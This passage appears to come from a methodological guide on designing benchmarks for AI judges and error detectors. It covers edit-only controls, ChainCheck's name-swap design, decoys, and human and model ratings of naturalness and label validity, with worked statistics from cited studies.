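The discarded items are clearer evidence that salience matters. The judge flagged about 30% of the 20 discarded deletions and about 82% of the 20 discarded additions. This 52-point gap is 40 points (standard error about 16) larger than the gap among the matched items. The discarded deletions were mostly minor facts and the discarded additions mostly dramatic ones, which is the imbalance the builder set out to remove.

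The builder can reasonably say that the choice of facts inflated the original gap, but not that it created the whole gap. To claim that the judge has a particular weakness with absent information, the builder needs to add more deletions of important facts and more additions of dull ones. These would increase the overlap between the classes, whereas most new items like the original ones would have no match.

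## Controls that edit the item without creating the error

Even when matching makes two classes of error alike in length and salience, a flawed item still differs from an untouched one because it has been edited. Edit-only controls are items that have been edited but whose labels remain correct. The builder can measure how often the detector flags these controls, which isolates its response to editing, and subtract that rate from the detection rate on the flawed items.

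In the running example, the control for an added false fact is an added true fact, taken from the article and written in the same style. Deletions are harder to control, because deleting a fact usually creates an omission. As a control, the builder can delete one of two mentions of the same fact, or a detail that the graders agree the summary doesn't need. Suppose the builder makes 200 controls of each kind.

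| Edit | Flagged with the error | Flagged without the error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Deletion | 50% | 22% | 28 points |

The judge flags 20% of untouched summaries. A harmless deletion hardly changes that rate, but adding a true sentence raises it by 15 points. Subtracting these control effects reduces the gap between additions and deletions from 30 points to 17. The 17-point gap combines four uncertain rates, so its standard error is about 6.4 points and its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 29 points.

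### The additive model and its limits

Khanbayov and Kurban, who made the same kind of subtraction for judges that look at images, state the assumption behind it. They write the probability that an edit $E$ changes the verdict as

$$\pi_E = c(E) + \alpha$$

where $c(E)$ is the response to the changed content and $\alpha$ is the response to marks left by the editing tool. The model assumes that $\alpha$ does not depend on whether the content changed. For the control, the researchers use the same tool on a part of the image that has no bearing on the verdict. The content part is then zero, and the verdict changes with probability $\alpha$. Subtracting the control from the truth-reversing edit gives

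$$(c_{\text{flip}} + \alpha) - \alpha = c_{\text{flip}}$$

The subtraction is inaccurate if $\alpha$ differs between the two edits. Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of a judge that responds to the tool's marks only when they fall on a part of the image that matters. The control would then underestimate the artefact response, and part of that response would remain in the result.

Additivity also fails when the two responses overlap. A judge can flag a summary only once, so if it would have flagged an inserted sentence for its odd wording, the falsehood cannot raise the rate any further. If the two responses are independent, the flagging rate $p$ is

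$$p = \alpha + c - \alpha c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{p - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

For the running example, this gives (0.80 − 0.35)/0.65, or 69%, for additions and (0.50 − 0.22)/0.78, or 36%, for deletions. The gap is now 33 points instead of 17. The same four rates can imply either about half of the original 30-point gap or slightly more than all of it, depending on how the responses combine. A builder should publish all four rates, not only the difference. Graded scores reduce the problem because a score can fall once for the odd wording and again for the falsehood.

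Khanbayov and Kurban checked the size of the artefact response by calculating each judge's score with two controls. One only re-encoded the image, and the other, tool-matched control used the editing tool in an irrelevant place. Across eight judges and four datasets, the two results differed by 0.025 on average and by 0.125 at most. (The main text also gives 0.040 for a ninth judge, but according to the appendix the researchers collected no such records for it.) The largest difference amounts to two verdicts in a dataset of 16 images. Differences were also well above average for three judges on a set of 100 charts, where the tool-matched control lowered their scores by between 0.08 and 0.11, in one case from 0.38 to 0.27.

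The small average difference shows that the tool's marks seldom change a verdict when they fall somewhere irrelevant. Khanbayov and Kurban call this result consistent with the additive model, but it does not test additivity, because a judge that reacted to the marks only in relevant places would produce the same small difference.

### Edits too faint to register

A judge that uses the image can appear to ignore it if the edit is too faint for the judge to detect. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound, and subtraction cannot correct for it.

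To detect it, they add a measurement on the unedited image. The judge scores a sound piece of reasoning and a corrupted one, and $d$ is the rate at which it prefers the sound one. This requires the judge to read the original image but not the edit. Let $g$ be the judge's score after subtraction, and $r$ the rate at which its verdict changes when the researchers merely re-encode the image. Under the paper's assumptions, the fall in reading accuracy from the original image to the edited one is

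$$m = (d - g) - r$$

For Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about maps, $d$ was 0.727, $g$ was 0.364 and $r$ was 0.045, so $m$ is 0.318. The judge read the relevant detail correctly about 32 percentage points less often after the edit. Most of the gap between its score of 0.364 and a perfect 1 therefore comes from failures to read the original or the edited image, and the score is not evidence that the judge ignores images.

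In 6 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the score was below 0.20 even though the judge preferred the sound reasoning more than half the time. If the two pieces of reasoning are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignored the image could not prefer the sound one that often. An auditor choosing judges by this score alone would have rejected a judge that does use the image.

The formula assumes that a judge that misreads the original image never happens to read the planted false value. That assumption fails when a detail has only two possible values, as in two of the four datasets. Builders also can't rely on larger edits to solve the problem. When Khanbayov and Kurban varied how much they changed a bar in a chart, larger changes did not raise the scores of three of the four judges, and the fourth judge's scores barely changed.

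The builder can run a similar check on text by asking the judge whether the summary mentions the minister's resignation. If the judge correctly answers that it doesn't, but still passes the summary, misreading did not cause the error.

### ChainCheck's cells and contrasts

Han and colleagues built ChainCheck, their audit of tests for complete chains of evidence, around an edit-only control. Suppose a two-step question asks where a film's director was born. One passage says that Ana Ruiz directed the film, and another says that Ana Ruiz was born in Chile. ChainCheck replaces the name that links the passages, either in one of them or in both.

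| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Chain intact | **A, original:** both passages name Ana Ruiz | **B, consistent swap:** both passages name Eva Lind |
| Chain broken | **C:** nobody can build this cell | **D, broken swap:** the first passage names Ana Ruiz, the second Eva Lind |

An ordinary benchmark compares A, which has an intact chain and unedited text, with D, which has a broken chain and edited text. B is the edit-only control, because its passages are edited but still lead from the film to a birthplace. C would be the ideal comparison, with a broken chain and unedited text, but it can't be built because breaking the chain requires changing the text. ChainCheck can therefore measure the response to a broken chain only by comparing B with D, and the response to editing only by comparing A with B. Without C, it can't show whether the two responses interact, so it can't test the additive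 model.

The contrasts use pair AUC, so AUC(B > D) measures how often the system rates B as more complete than D.

$$\text{chain effect} = \text{AUC}(B > D) - 0.5$$

$$\text{edit effect} = \text{AUC}(A > B) - 0.5$$

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{chain effect} - |\text{edit effect}|$$

Each effect is 0 when the system does not respond and 0.5 when it responds in every case. Positive selectivity means the system responds more to the broken chain than to the editing.

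The table covers two systems tested on 324 cases from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. One is a probe that Han and colleagues trained to distinguish A from D. The other is an untrained judge, a language model that answers yes or no.

| | Trained probe | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, AUC(A > D) | 0.968 | 0.889 |
| AUC(B > D) | 0.475 | 0.812 |
| AUC(A > B) | 0.938 | 0.602 |
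| Chain effect | −0.025 | +0.312 |
| Edit effect | +0.438 | +0.102 |
| Selectivity | −0.463 | +0.210 |

The probe has a higher ordinary score than the judge, but it has learned to detect editing. It picks the original over the consistently swapped version in 94% of cases, although both are complete, and when both versions contain a swap, it identifies the broken one no better than chance. The judge responds much more strongly to the chain.

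Swapping real names produces false statements about real people and places, so some of the judge's response to editing may come from what it already knows. When Han and colleagues used invented names, on 224 cases, the judge's edit effect was 0.000, while the probe's stayed about the same, at 0.464.

### How far ChainCheck's results depend on its construction

Han and colleagues chose substitution because deletion leaves an obvious trace. They gave a classifier only surface features (keyword relevance, word overlap, length and near-duplicate passages). It separated the original sets from the broken ones with an AUC of 0.959 when the builder had removed all the supporting passages, and 0.922 when the builder had removed one step. With substitution, the AUC was only 0.568, below the limit of 0.65 that the researchers had set in advance.

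Substitution can leave a trace that is detectable without comparing passages. In a later experiment on 2,214 pairs from HotpotQA, another dataset of multi-step questions, the researchers used a language model to score how probable each passage was. This scorer looks at one passage at a time, so it cannot tell whether the names in two passages agree. It still ranked the original set above the broken one with an AUC of 0.997. The 11 systems under test scored between 0.732 and 0.998 on the same pairs, so even the best score is not evidence that a system read the chain.

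The two baselines ran on different datasets, but the contrast between them makes sense. Swapping a name makes the passage less probable but doesn't change its overlap with the question, which the surface classifier measures.

Ratings of naturalness suggest the same thing. Han and colleagues asked three language models whether single passages read naturally, without telling them which ones contained a swap. The average probability of a "yes" was 0.50 to 0.60 lower for the swapped passages. Ratings were almost identical for two different substitute names, so the particular name made little difference. Human readers might not find the swaps as odd as the models did.

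The control was also mismatched, because the consistent swap changes two passages and the broken swap changes only one. A system that scores edited passages lower will tend to score the consistent version (B) below the broken one (D), which lowers its chain effect even if it follows the chain correctly. To correct this, the researchers built a new broken version with a third name in the first passage, so that both versions had two edited passages. The probe's chain effect then went from −0.205 to +0.180 on 122 further MuSiQue cases, and from −0.276 to +0.306 on 98 cases with invented names.

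In the original figures, the probe appeared to favour broken chains over intact ones, probably because of the unequal editing. Han and colleagues do not attribute this to the number of edits alone, because a second edit can also make the text less coherent. The new broken version also contains two new names, while the consistent swap contains one. After matching, the probe still responded more to editing than to the chain, with a selectivity of −0.279, compared with −0.656 before.

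Han and colleagues defined selectivity after seeing their first results, so they fixed two predictions before scoring any more data. They predicted that every trained system would have a large edit effect and negative selectivity, and that the untrained judge would have positive selectivity. Both predictions held on the 122 MuSiQue cases, though many of those cases share documents and so are not independent. Neither held on 2,276 HotpotQA cases that share no documents, where one of the six trained systems had a selectivity of about zero and the judge's was 0.018, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.042.

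The large edit effects carried over to HotpotQA, ranging from 0.358 to 0.474 among those six trained systems. The balance between the two responses was less stable. Matching the amount of editing raised the judge's selectivity on these cases from 0.018 to 0.171 and the probe's from −0.240 to −0.019. Selectivity therefore depends on the dataset and the details of the control, and a builder should not quote it as a fixed property of a system.

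A further design cancels the traces of individual passages. It uses two substitute names in all four combinations.

| First passage | Second passage | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Eva Lind | Eva Lind | Intact |
| Mia Holt | Mia Holt | Intact |
| Mia Holt | Eva Lind | Broken |
| Eva Lind | Mia Holt | Broken |

Each edited passage appears once in an intact set and once in a broken one. If a system scores every passage separately and adds up the scores, a preference for the passage with "Eva Lind" helps it in one comparison and hurts it equally in another. Averaging AUC over the four comparisons of an intact set with a broken one, and subtracting 0.5, therefore gives exactly zero for such a system. The passage-by-passage scorer that had reached 0.997 scored zero on this measure, while the 11 systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484 out of a possible 0.5.

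So the systems respond to something beyond the separate passages, but it may be very simple, since a program that only checks whether the two names match reaches the full 0.5. The same experiment confirmed that the systems respond to editing, as all 11 tended to score a broken set with two edited passages below a broken set with one.

### Three simpler controls

ChainCheck needs items with a name that recurs in a known structure. Other benchmarks can often use something simpler.

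With generated images, the builder can ask the editing program to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' explanations mention the objects that influence their answers. The researchers removed an object from each image and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. For 500 of the images, they also asked the same program to preserve the content.

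| Order of the model's response | Editor told to preserve the image | Editor told to remove an object |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 0.0348 | 0.0960 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.0787 | 0.1381 |

Removing an object has a larger effect than the no-change edit in both rows, so editing marks alone do not explain the shift. They may explain a lot of it, though, since the no-change edit produced 36% of the full shift when the model answered first and 57% when it reasoned first. The difference between the two edits is about 0.06 in both rows, which fits an additive account in which reasoning first makes the answers less stable without changing the response to the missing object. All these figures come from one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

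A no-change edit also leaves out part of the trace that removing an object leaves, because the editor has no hole to fill. Khanbayov and Kurban's control, which makes a real edit in an irrelevant place, is closer to the edit under study. For text, the equivalent of a no-change edit is to ask the language model that writes the errors to rewrite a summary without changing any facts.

Decoys suit items with a short, replaceable answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, examined whether AI agents answer questions correctly because they come across the answer while searching. For each of 135 HotpotQA questions, they wrote a sentence with one slot and added it to a document the agent could search. The slot held the correct answer in one version and a decoy in the other. The decoy was the answer to another question, chosen to be of the same type (a number, a name or other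 text) and as close as possible in length.

| Model | No added sentence | Correct answer added | Decoy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The two versions differ only in the value, so the presence of an extra sentence does not explain Llama's 26-point difference. Luo and Peng say that their comparison combines help from the right value with interference from the wrong one. Compared with the untouched version, the correct answer raised Llama's accuracy by 18 points and the decoy lowered it by 8. Without the untouched version, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the decoy.

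In a stricter version for one model, Luo and Peng removed the fixed title and other stylistic clues from the added material. Accuracy was 63.0% with the correct answer and 38.5% with the decoy, so the difference remained at about 24 points. The method restricts the choice of items. Answers averaged about 2.5 words for the questions Luo and Peng could use and 8.2 words for those they had to reject.

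An error-detection benchmark can instead fill the same slot with a true statement for the control and a false one for the commission. In the running example, the builder adds a sentence such as "The talks lasted four days", using the true number in the control and a false one in the commission. The two summaries then have nearly the same length and wording, and the added sentence is in nearly the same position. This method works for additions but provides no control for deletions.

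The third approach, suited to collections whose classes came from different sources, is to pass both classes through one processing pipeline. This removes traces of the source instead of measuring them. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, 2026) assembled 2.8 million texts that people had accepted or rejected, upvoted or ignored. For some tasks, the posts moderators had removed came from existing research collections, while the researchers gathered the surviving posts themselves. They standardised both groups with the same program and deleted moderation notices from both. They then trained a classifier on short strings of characters to detect any remaining traces, and rebuilt the tasks that failed this check.

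They applied the same principle to transcripts of sketches from a television programme. They matched 36 broadcast sketches with 36 that had been cut, based on how speech recognition had transcribed them. With so few items, a check for leftover traces has little statistical power. The AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.07, so even a score of 0.60 could plausibly be due to chance.

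In the running example, shared processing would mean having one language model rewrite all 600 summaries. That could remove stranded words and odd sentences, and it would avoid the problem in Devbunova's experiment, where a model rewrote only some of the items. But the rewriter might correct a false statement or drop a true one, so the builder would have to recheck every label.

### Traces that the controls introduce

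| Control | When a builder can use it | Trace or bias it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent swap | The same name or value occurs in several places | More edits than the flawed item has, and conflicts with real-world knowledge |
| Same edit in an irrelevant place | Some content has no effect on the label | The altered content is less important, so the edit may be less conspicuous |
| No-change edit | A program re-creates the whole item | The control lacks the patch where content would have changed |
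| Decoy | A short value fills a fixed slot | The wrong value misleads the detector or is too implausible |
| Shared re-processing | One program can handle both classes without changing the labels | The program repairs some errors, creates others or adds its own style |

Some of these problems are hard to foresee. In ChainCheck, 125 of 463 candidate sets failed an automatic check because the consistent swap had changed words that a passage shared with the question. Only the controls had this change, so it would have distorted the edit effect. Earlier checks of the broken versions had not caught it.

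Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar problem with their map questions, which ask for the capital of a highlighted state. They planted a false capital in the reasoning and expected judges to need the map to reject it. Judges without the image rejected it almost every time, because the false capital was hardly ever among the question's four answer options. After they restricted the false capitals to those options, judges without the image preferred the correct reasoning between 36% and 64% of the time. The restriction reduced the number of usable questions from 48 to 22.

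A builder can check for such problems by running the partial-input baselines on the flawed items and their controls. If a classifier given only the summaries can tell false additions from true ones, the control has either failed to remove the artefact or added one. The baseline should include a language model's estimate of how probable the text is, because such an estimate detected what ChainCheck's word-overlap features missed.

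Planting a known artefact in the data also helps confirm that the check can find one. Spangher and colleagues planted several in their own data, for example by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others, and their audit found them all. The builder of the running example could add a double space to half of the false additions and a tenth of the true ones. If the baseline still scores at chance, its low score on the real items is not evidence that they are free of artefacts.

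## Human ratings of naturalness and label validity

The checks described so far rely mostly on features that a program can measure, so they can miss an artefact that the builder did not anticipate. A person reading a summary may notice such an artefact because a sentence seems odd. People can also check whether the summary contains the error named in its label.

### Two separate questions

To rate naturalness, a person reads the summary alone and judges how much it resembles unaltered writing. This can reveal stranded connecting words, sudden changes of style and garbled phrases. To judge label validity, a person compares the summary with the article and decides whether the supposed error is there. This can reveal facts that were deleted from one sentence but remain in another, and additions that were meant to be false but are true.

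An item can pass the naturalness test and fail the label test, or the reverse. A deletion that strands a "however" does omit something, but the text reads oddly. Deleting one of two mentions of a fact may leave a text that reads well but omits nothing. Raters answering these two questions won't detect that the summaries with deletions are ten words shorter than the untouched ones, because a slightly shorter summary is neither odd nor wrongly labelled. Ratings therefore can't replace length matching or partial-input baselines.

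### What people notice in altered text

Much of the evidence comes from research on fooling text classifiers. A program replaces words in a text until the classifier gives the wrong answer, and the replacements should leave the meaning unchanged. The edited texts therefore resemble edit-only controls.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people make such edits better than programs do. They asked 43 crowd workers to replace single words in film reviews until a classifier misjudged whether the review was positive or negative. Four programs attacked the same 170 reviews. One group of 120 people then rated the sentiment of the texts on a five-point scale, and another 120 rated their naturalness, with an average of 3.55 ratings per text. The table covers the edits that fooled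 the classifier, and its naturalness figures include only those that also kept the original sentiment.

| Source of the edits | Kept the original sentiment | Average fall in naturalness (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 0.50 (1.25) |
| Genetic | 86% | −0.16 (1.16) |
| TextFooler | 93% | 0.67 (1.32) |
| BAE | 82% | 0.20 (1.33) |
| SememePSO | 82% | 0.17 (1.28) |

People preserved the sentiment much less often than the programs did. Their edits did not differ significantly from any program's in naturalness, but the comparisons were imprecise. The interval for the difference between people and TextFooler ran from −0.41 to 0.67 standard deviations, so a moderate difference in either direction was possible.

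*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study with 378 participants and nine programs that altered text. Each participant read five altered and five untouched reviews, one at a time and in random order. For each review, they judged the sentiment and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the untouched ones. Their sentiment judgements matched the original label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the untouched ones.

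Without the unaltered reviews as a baseline, the altered ones would have looked worse than they were. Raters were suspicious of about a fifth of the unaltered reviews and disagreed with the label on 11% of them, so the alterations account for only about 39 percentage points of the suspicion and 17 points of the disagreement on the altered reviews.

The study also shows why raters need to be asked about both naturalness and label validity. Texts altered by BAE and CLARE aroused less suspicion than texts from most of the other programs (50.6% and 55.9%). But they had the worst label validity. For each program, only 55.4% of judgements matched the original label, which is close to guessing. BAE had done much better in 2021, perhaps because the 2023 texts had at most 50 words, so one replacement could affect the meaning more.

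Later studies have found that the results depend heavily on the kind of edit. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on automated peer review and found that readers had trouble spotting synonym replacements even when they knew the paper had been altered. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), human evaluators judged that only 11% of the altered texts kept their meaning. One edit turned a professional athlete into a "professional maid". The researchers also examined a sample themselves and found that about half of the supposedly harmless edits had introduced false information.

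Language models can introduce a pattern when they rewrite texts that is hard to notice in a single text. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares how people and language models rewrite true and deceptive statements. The models raised a measure of tone by 15.31 points on average, while people lowered it by 0.95. A reader could find every rewritten statement natural without noticing that the collection had become more positive. A classifier trained on many examples is better suited to finding such a pattern.

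### A rating protocol

For the running example, the builder could proceed as follows.

1. Draw 60 deletions, 60 additions and 60 untouched summaries at random, and shuffle them together.
2. Recruit raters who do not know which summaries the builder edited or how the judge scored them.
3. Give the raters a written definition of naturalness and some practice items with feedback.
4. Show one summary at a time, without its article, and avoid showing a rater two versions of the same summary.
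5. Collect at least five ratings of each summary, and spread a fixed set of calibration items through the session.
6. Give the summaries and articles to a second group of raters, who judge label validity.
7. Publish the distribution of ratings for each class and the agreement between raters.

Cao, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints*, followed similar steps to rate the naturalness of short sentences. To continue, participants had to place three practice sentences on the correct side of the scale's midpoint within two attempts. They then rated eight calibration sentences of known quality, and 42 more appeared among the test sentences. Calibration sentences matter because a rater who sees only good sentences may start giving low scores to slightly awkward ones.

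Raters also differ in how they use a scale. To select calibration sentences, Cao and colleagues converted each person's ratings into standard deviations from that person's own average, which makes generous and harsh raters comparable. This works only if raters see a similar mix of items, because otherwise the conversion also removes real differences in quality.

Using separate raters for naturalness and label validity helps, since someone who has just found a false statement may be inclined to call the text unnatural. For *TaeBench* (2024), a benchmark of toxic text altered to escape detection, three annotators judged toxicity and three judged naturalness. If the three votes on a label were not unanimous, a fourth person decided it.

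The main alternative to a rating scale is a forced choice, in which the rater sees both versions of a summary and picks the altered one, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A forced choice is sensitive to small differences, but seeing both versions draws attention to the edit, and the judge in the running example never sees both. A rater could also identify deletions by choosing the shorter text. A forced choice is therefore better for detecting any trace of editing, while a rating scale is closer to the judge's task.

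In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) had observers rate original and altered images in separate trials, then subtracted one average rating from the other for each matched pair. This avoids side-by-side comparison while still removing differences in how natural the original images looked. However, a rater can remember the first version, and this risk is greater with summaries than with a long series of similar images.

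Fukiage collected an average of 26 to 36 ratings per image, far more than most text studies. If ratings of one item have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of their average is 0.58 with three raters, 0.45 with five and 0.20 with 26. A few raters per item are enough to compare large classes, but not to decide reliably which items are odd.

### Why equal averages can be misleading

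Suppose the builder of the running example has naturalness ratings for all the edited summaries, and both classes average 4.0 out of 5.

| Summaries | Number | Average naturalness | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking deletions | 170 | 4.3 | 73 (43%) |
| Odd deletions | 30 | 2.3 | 27 (90%) |
| All deletions | 200 | 4.0 | 100 (50%) |
| All additions, none of them odd | 200 | 4.0 | 160 (80%) |

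The averages hide 30 deletions with obvious damage, which the judge flags almost every time. Excluding them lowers the detection rate for deletions from 50% to 43% and widens the gap from 30 points to 37. The builder would find the problem by plotting the ratings or reporting the share of items in each class that score below 3.

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) relies on averages of this kind. People rated how well deceptive statements fitted a summary of the events they described. The original statements averaged 3.89 and two sets of altered ones averaged 3.83 and 3.85, and the paper concludes that the alterations were valid. But the average would also fall by 0.06 if 3% of the statements dropped by two points and the rest did not change.

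Builders should also compare the classes' ratings with each other, as well as with a pass mark. If additions average 4.6 and deletions 3.8, both pass a threshold of 3.5, but the deletions still read less naturally, and the judge could react to that. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in research plans, includes such a comparison. Two machine-learning researchers, blind to each item's source, gave positive realism judgements for 93% of 50 real items and 91% of 50 synthetic ones. The standard error of that difference could be as high as 5 points, so the synthetic items might still be noticeably less realistic. An equivalence test would address this more directly than a failure to find a significant difference.

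### How the question changes the answer

People may call a text unnatural because it is badly written or because it describes something unlikely. Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two by telling participants that a natural sentence follows the structural rules of English. They gave a sentence about a sleeping toothbrush as an example of one that is "somewhat natural" but makes no sense. Participants still rated improbable sentences such as "The strawberry smashed the potatoes" lower than plausible ones such as "The cook smashed the potatoes". In the statistical model, improbable content lowered ratings by 2.15 on the log-odds scale, and broken grammar lowered them by 4.52.

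Naturalness ratings can complicate comparisons between omissions and commissions. An invented resignation may get a low rating because the event is surprising, even if the sentence fits the summary perfectly. The benchmark's builder could then mistake a surprising event for poor editing. Asking separately "Does any wording seem out of place?" and "Does any event seem unlikely?" would help to distinguish the two problems.

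The definition of naturalness should also fit the material. *TaeBench* counts text as natural if a person could plausibly have written it, even in "internet language" that breaks school grammar rules. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), annotators are instead asked which of two altered texts sounds more "authentic", and the guidelines describe an inauthentic text as one that seems manipulated, fake or unnatural. This wording makes trust part of the judgement, so a false but well-written claim might score badly.

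Telling raters how many words were altered also affects how many they find. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants found 45.28% of the altered words when they suspected a text and could select any number of words, and 52.38% when they knew the exact number. The task with a known number included texts that participants might not have suspected, so knowing the number may help more than these figures suggest.

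In the same study, when participants saw each altered text alone, the reported rate of grammatical errors was lowest for BERTAttack (23.7%) and highest for CLARE (53.8%). When they also saw the original and judged whether the alteration had added errors, the order reversed, with 55.4% for BERTAttack and 16.4% for CLARE. The reversal may be due to a coding error rather than the different wording of the questions, because the first question was whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors.

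If the analysis mistakenly counted "yes" as an error, correcting this would change the rank correlation between the two sets of results across the nine programs from −0.80 to +0.80. The same mistake would explain why texts with reported errors apparently seemed less suspicious than texts without them. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead conclude that grammar does not explain perceived naturalness. Benchmark builders can avoid this ambiguity by wording every question so that "yes" means a problem.

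### Audits of label validity

Qiu and colleagues checked labels in NEI-CAP, their study of insufficient evidence in fact verification. Two annotators independently judged 250 claims paired with passages that should have been insufficient to settle them. The annotators could not see the intended labels, the models' predictions or how the items had been constructed. After resolving disagreements, they accepted 89.2% of the items. The evidence supported the claim in 5.6% and refuted it in 5.2%. Under the original labels, correct answers to those 27 items would have counted as errors.

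The annotators agreed on 94.8% of their initial decisions about whether an item was valid, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.743, because chance agreement is high when most items get the same label. Two people who each accepted about 89% of the items at random would agree about 80% of the time. The annotators' agreement was roughly 15 percentage points higher, out of a possible 20, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. The 95% interval ran from 0.589 to 0.866, partly because so few items were invalid.

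Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when one label is very common. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) uses it in an audit of Korean speech benchmarks, where two annotators checked each of 360 items. They agreed on 92.1% of decisions about whether a question was answerable, with an AC1 of 0.91. NEI-CAP's annotators would also have had an AC1 above 0.9, so one benchmark's AC1 is not comparable with another's kappa. Reporting raw agreement and the share of items with each label lets readers calculate either.

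Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the annotators have to make. When both of NEI-CAP's annotators thought the evidence was insufficient, they agreed on the type of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.363. Most of these disagreements did not affect which items the researchers used as hard cases.

Items with valid labels can still contain artefacts. Among items that the annotators had approved, a simple classifier using features such as length and word overlap was 99.7% accurate at distinguishing near-miss and cited passages from passages taken from the same document as the real evidence.

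Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, audited errors that a language model had planted in scientific papers. A second model had already filtered out edits that looked like typing mistakes or did not create a real error. One of the researchers examined 40 of the remaining edits and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous.

| Type of planted error | Valid |
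|---|---|
| Surface mathematical edits | 8 of 10 |
| False claims | 7 of 10 |
| Faulty reasoning | 9 of 10 |
| Experimental errors | 9 of 10 |

The overall rate is 82.5%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 91%. The sample gave equal weight to the four error types, but the benchmark contains far fewer reasoning errors than errors of the other types. Weighting by the actual mix lowers the estimate to about 80%. Some invalid items were also conspicuous. In one, an edit had replaced a number's multiplication sign, leaving the number with two exponents. A review system could flag that damage without assessing the science.

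The audit may also have been too lenient, because the researcher saw the generator's explanation of each error and the second model's evidence for it, which can make a doubtful error seem convincing. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer from the text provided, has the same weakness, since its single expert saw the intended type and intensity of each edit. In *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of errors planted in papers, annotators accepted 53 of 59 errors by one model and 57 of 59 by another. These higher rates may reflect better errors or a different standard of judgement.

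Raters need some direction, because an unprompted reader may miss a genuine but inconspicuous omission. In the running example, the builder could ask whether the summary states a particular fact from the article, without revealing whether anyone had deleted it. Asking the same question about untouched summaries would keep raters from learning that the answer is usually no. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, instead shows annotators the two versions side by side with the changes highlighted. Annotators can then easily check the edit and whether the original already contained the error, but because of the highlighting they cannot judge how natural the text would seem to an ordinary reader.

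A builder can estimate how much invalid labels affect the results. Suppose that 12% of the deletions and 3% of the additions in the running example do not contain an error. They are then equivalent to edit-only controls, which the judge flagged 22% of the time for deletions and 35% for additions. If $p$ is the measured detection rate, $e$ the share of invalid items and $\alpha$ the rate for the controls, the rate on valid items is

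$$p_{\text{valid}} = \frac{p - e\alpha}{1-e}$$

This gives about 54% for deletions and 81% for additions, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 28. Wrong labels explain little of the gap in this case. Removing the invalid items is better than relying on this correction, because those items may be easier or harder than the controls.

### Machine substitutes for raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so builders often use programs for part of the work. A string comparison can verify that an edit changed only the intended words. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a fault that such a comparison can catch. A length limit had cut a language model's false answers to a few words, which created a spurious 32-point difference in one judge's accuracy between Turkish and English.

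The effect persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. Aggregate statistics did not reveal the fault, which the researchers found only by reading the answers. In a small test set made by editing correct answers, a string comparison of each edited answer with its original caught every instance of a similar fault. But string comparison can't show whether a deleted fact still appears in different words, whether a new statement is false, or whether the result reads naturally.

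Grammar checkers are also limited. One widely used program found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts in the 2023 study, while participants thought the alterations had added errors in 40.6%.

Language models can answer both of the questions put to human raters, and three models rated naturalness for ChainCheck. Agreement between models and people varies greatly. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.861 between a model's fluency scores and human scores on 100 outputs. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares a model's scores with human scores for three kinds of work that people produced with AI help, and reports rank correlations of 0.575 for image generation but only 0.171 and 0.156 for the two writing tasks. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the low correlations, because it limits how well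 any model can match them.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly, or adding more models, does not ensure that the ratings match people's. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) shows that a model can give nearly the same scores each time and still agree poorly with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with human raters. On subjective questions, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much. Most of that gap disappeared on a question with a verifiable answer. Language models may therefore be better substitutes for people in checking labels than in rating naturalness.

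A model rater may also share the weaknesses of the model under test. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when language models generate and filter the errors, the remaining errors may be ones that language models easily detect. The benchmark would then overstate how well a language-model reviewer detects the errors that matter to experts.

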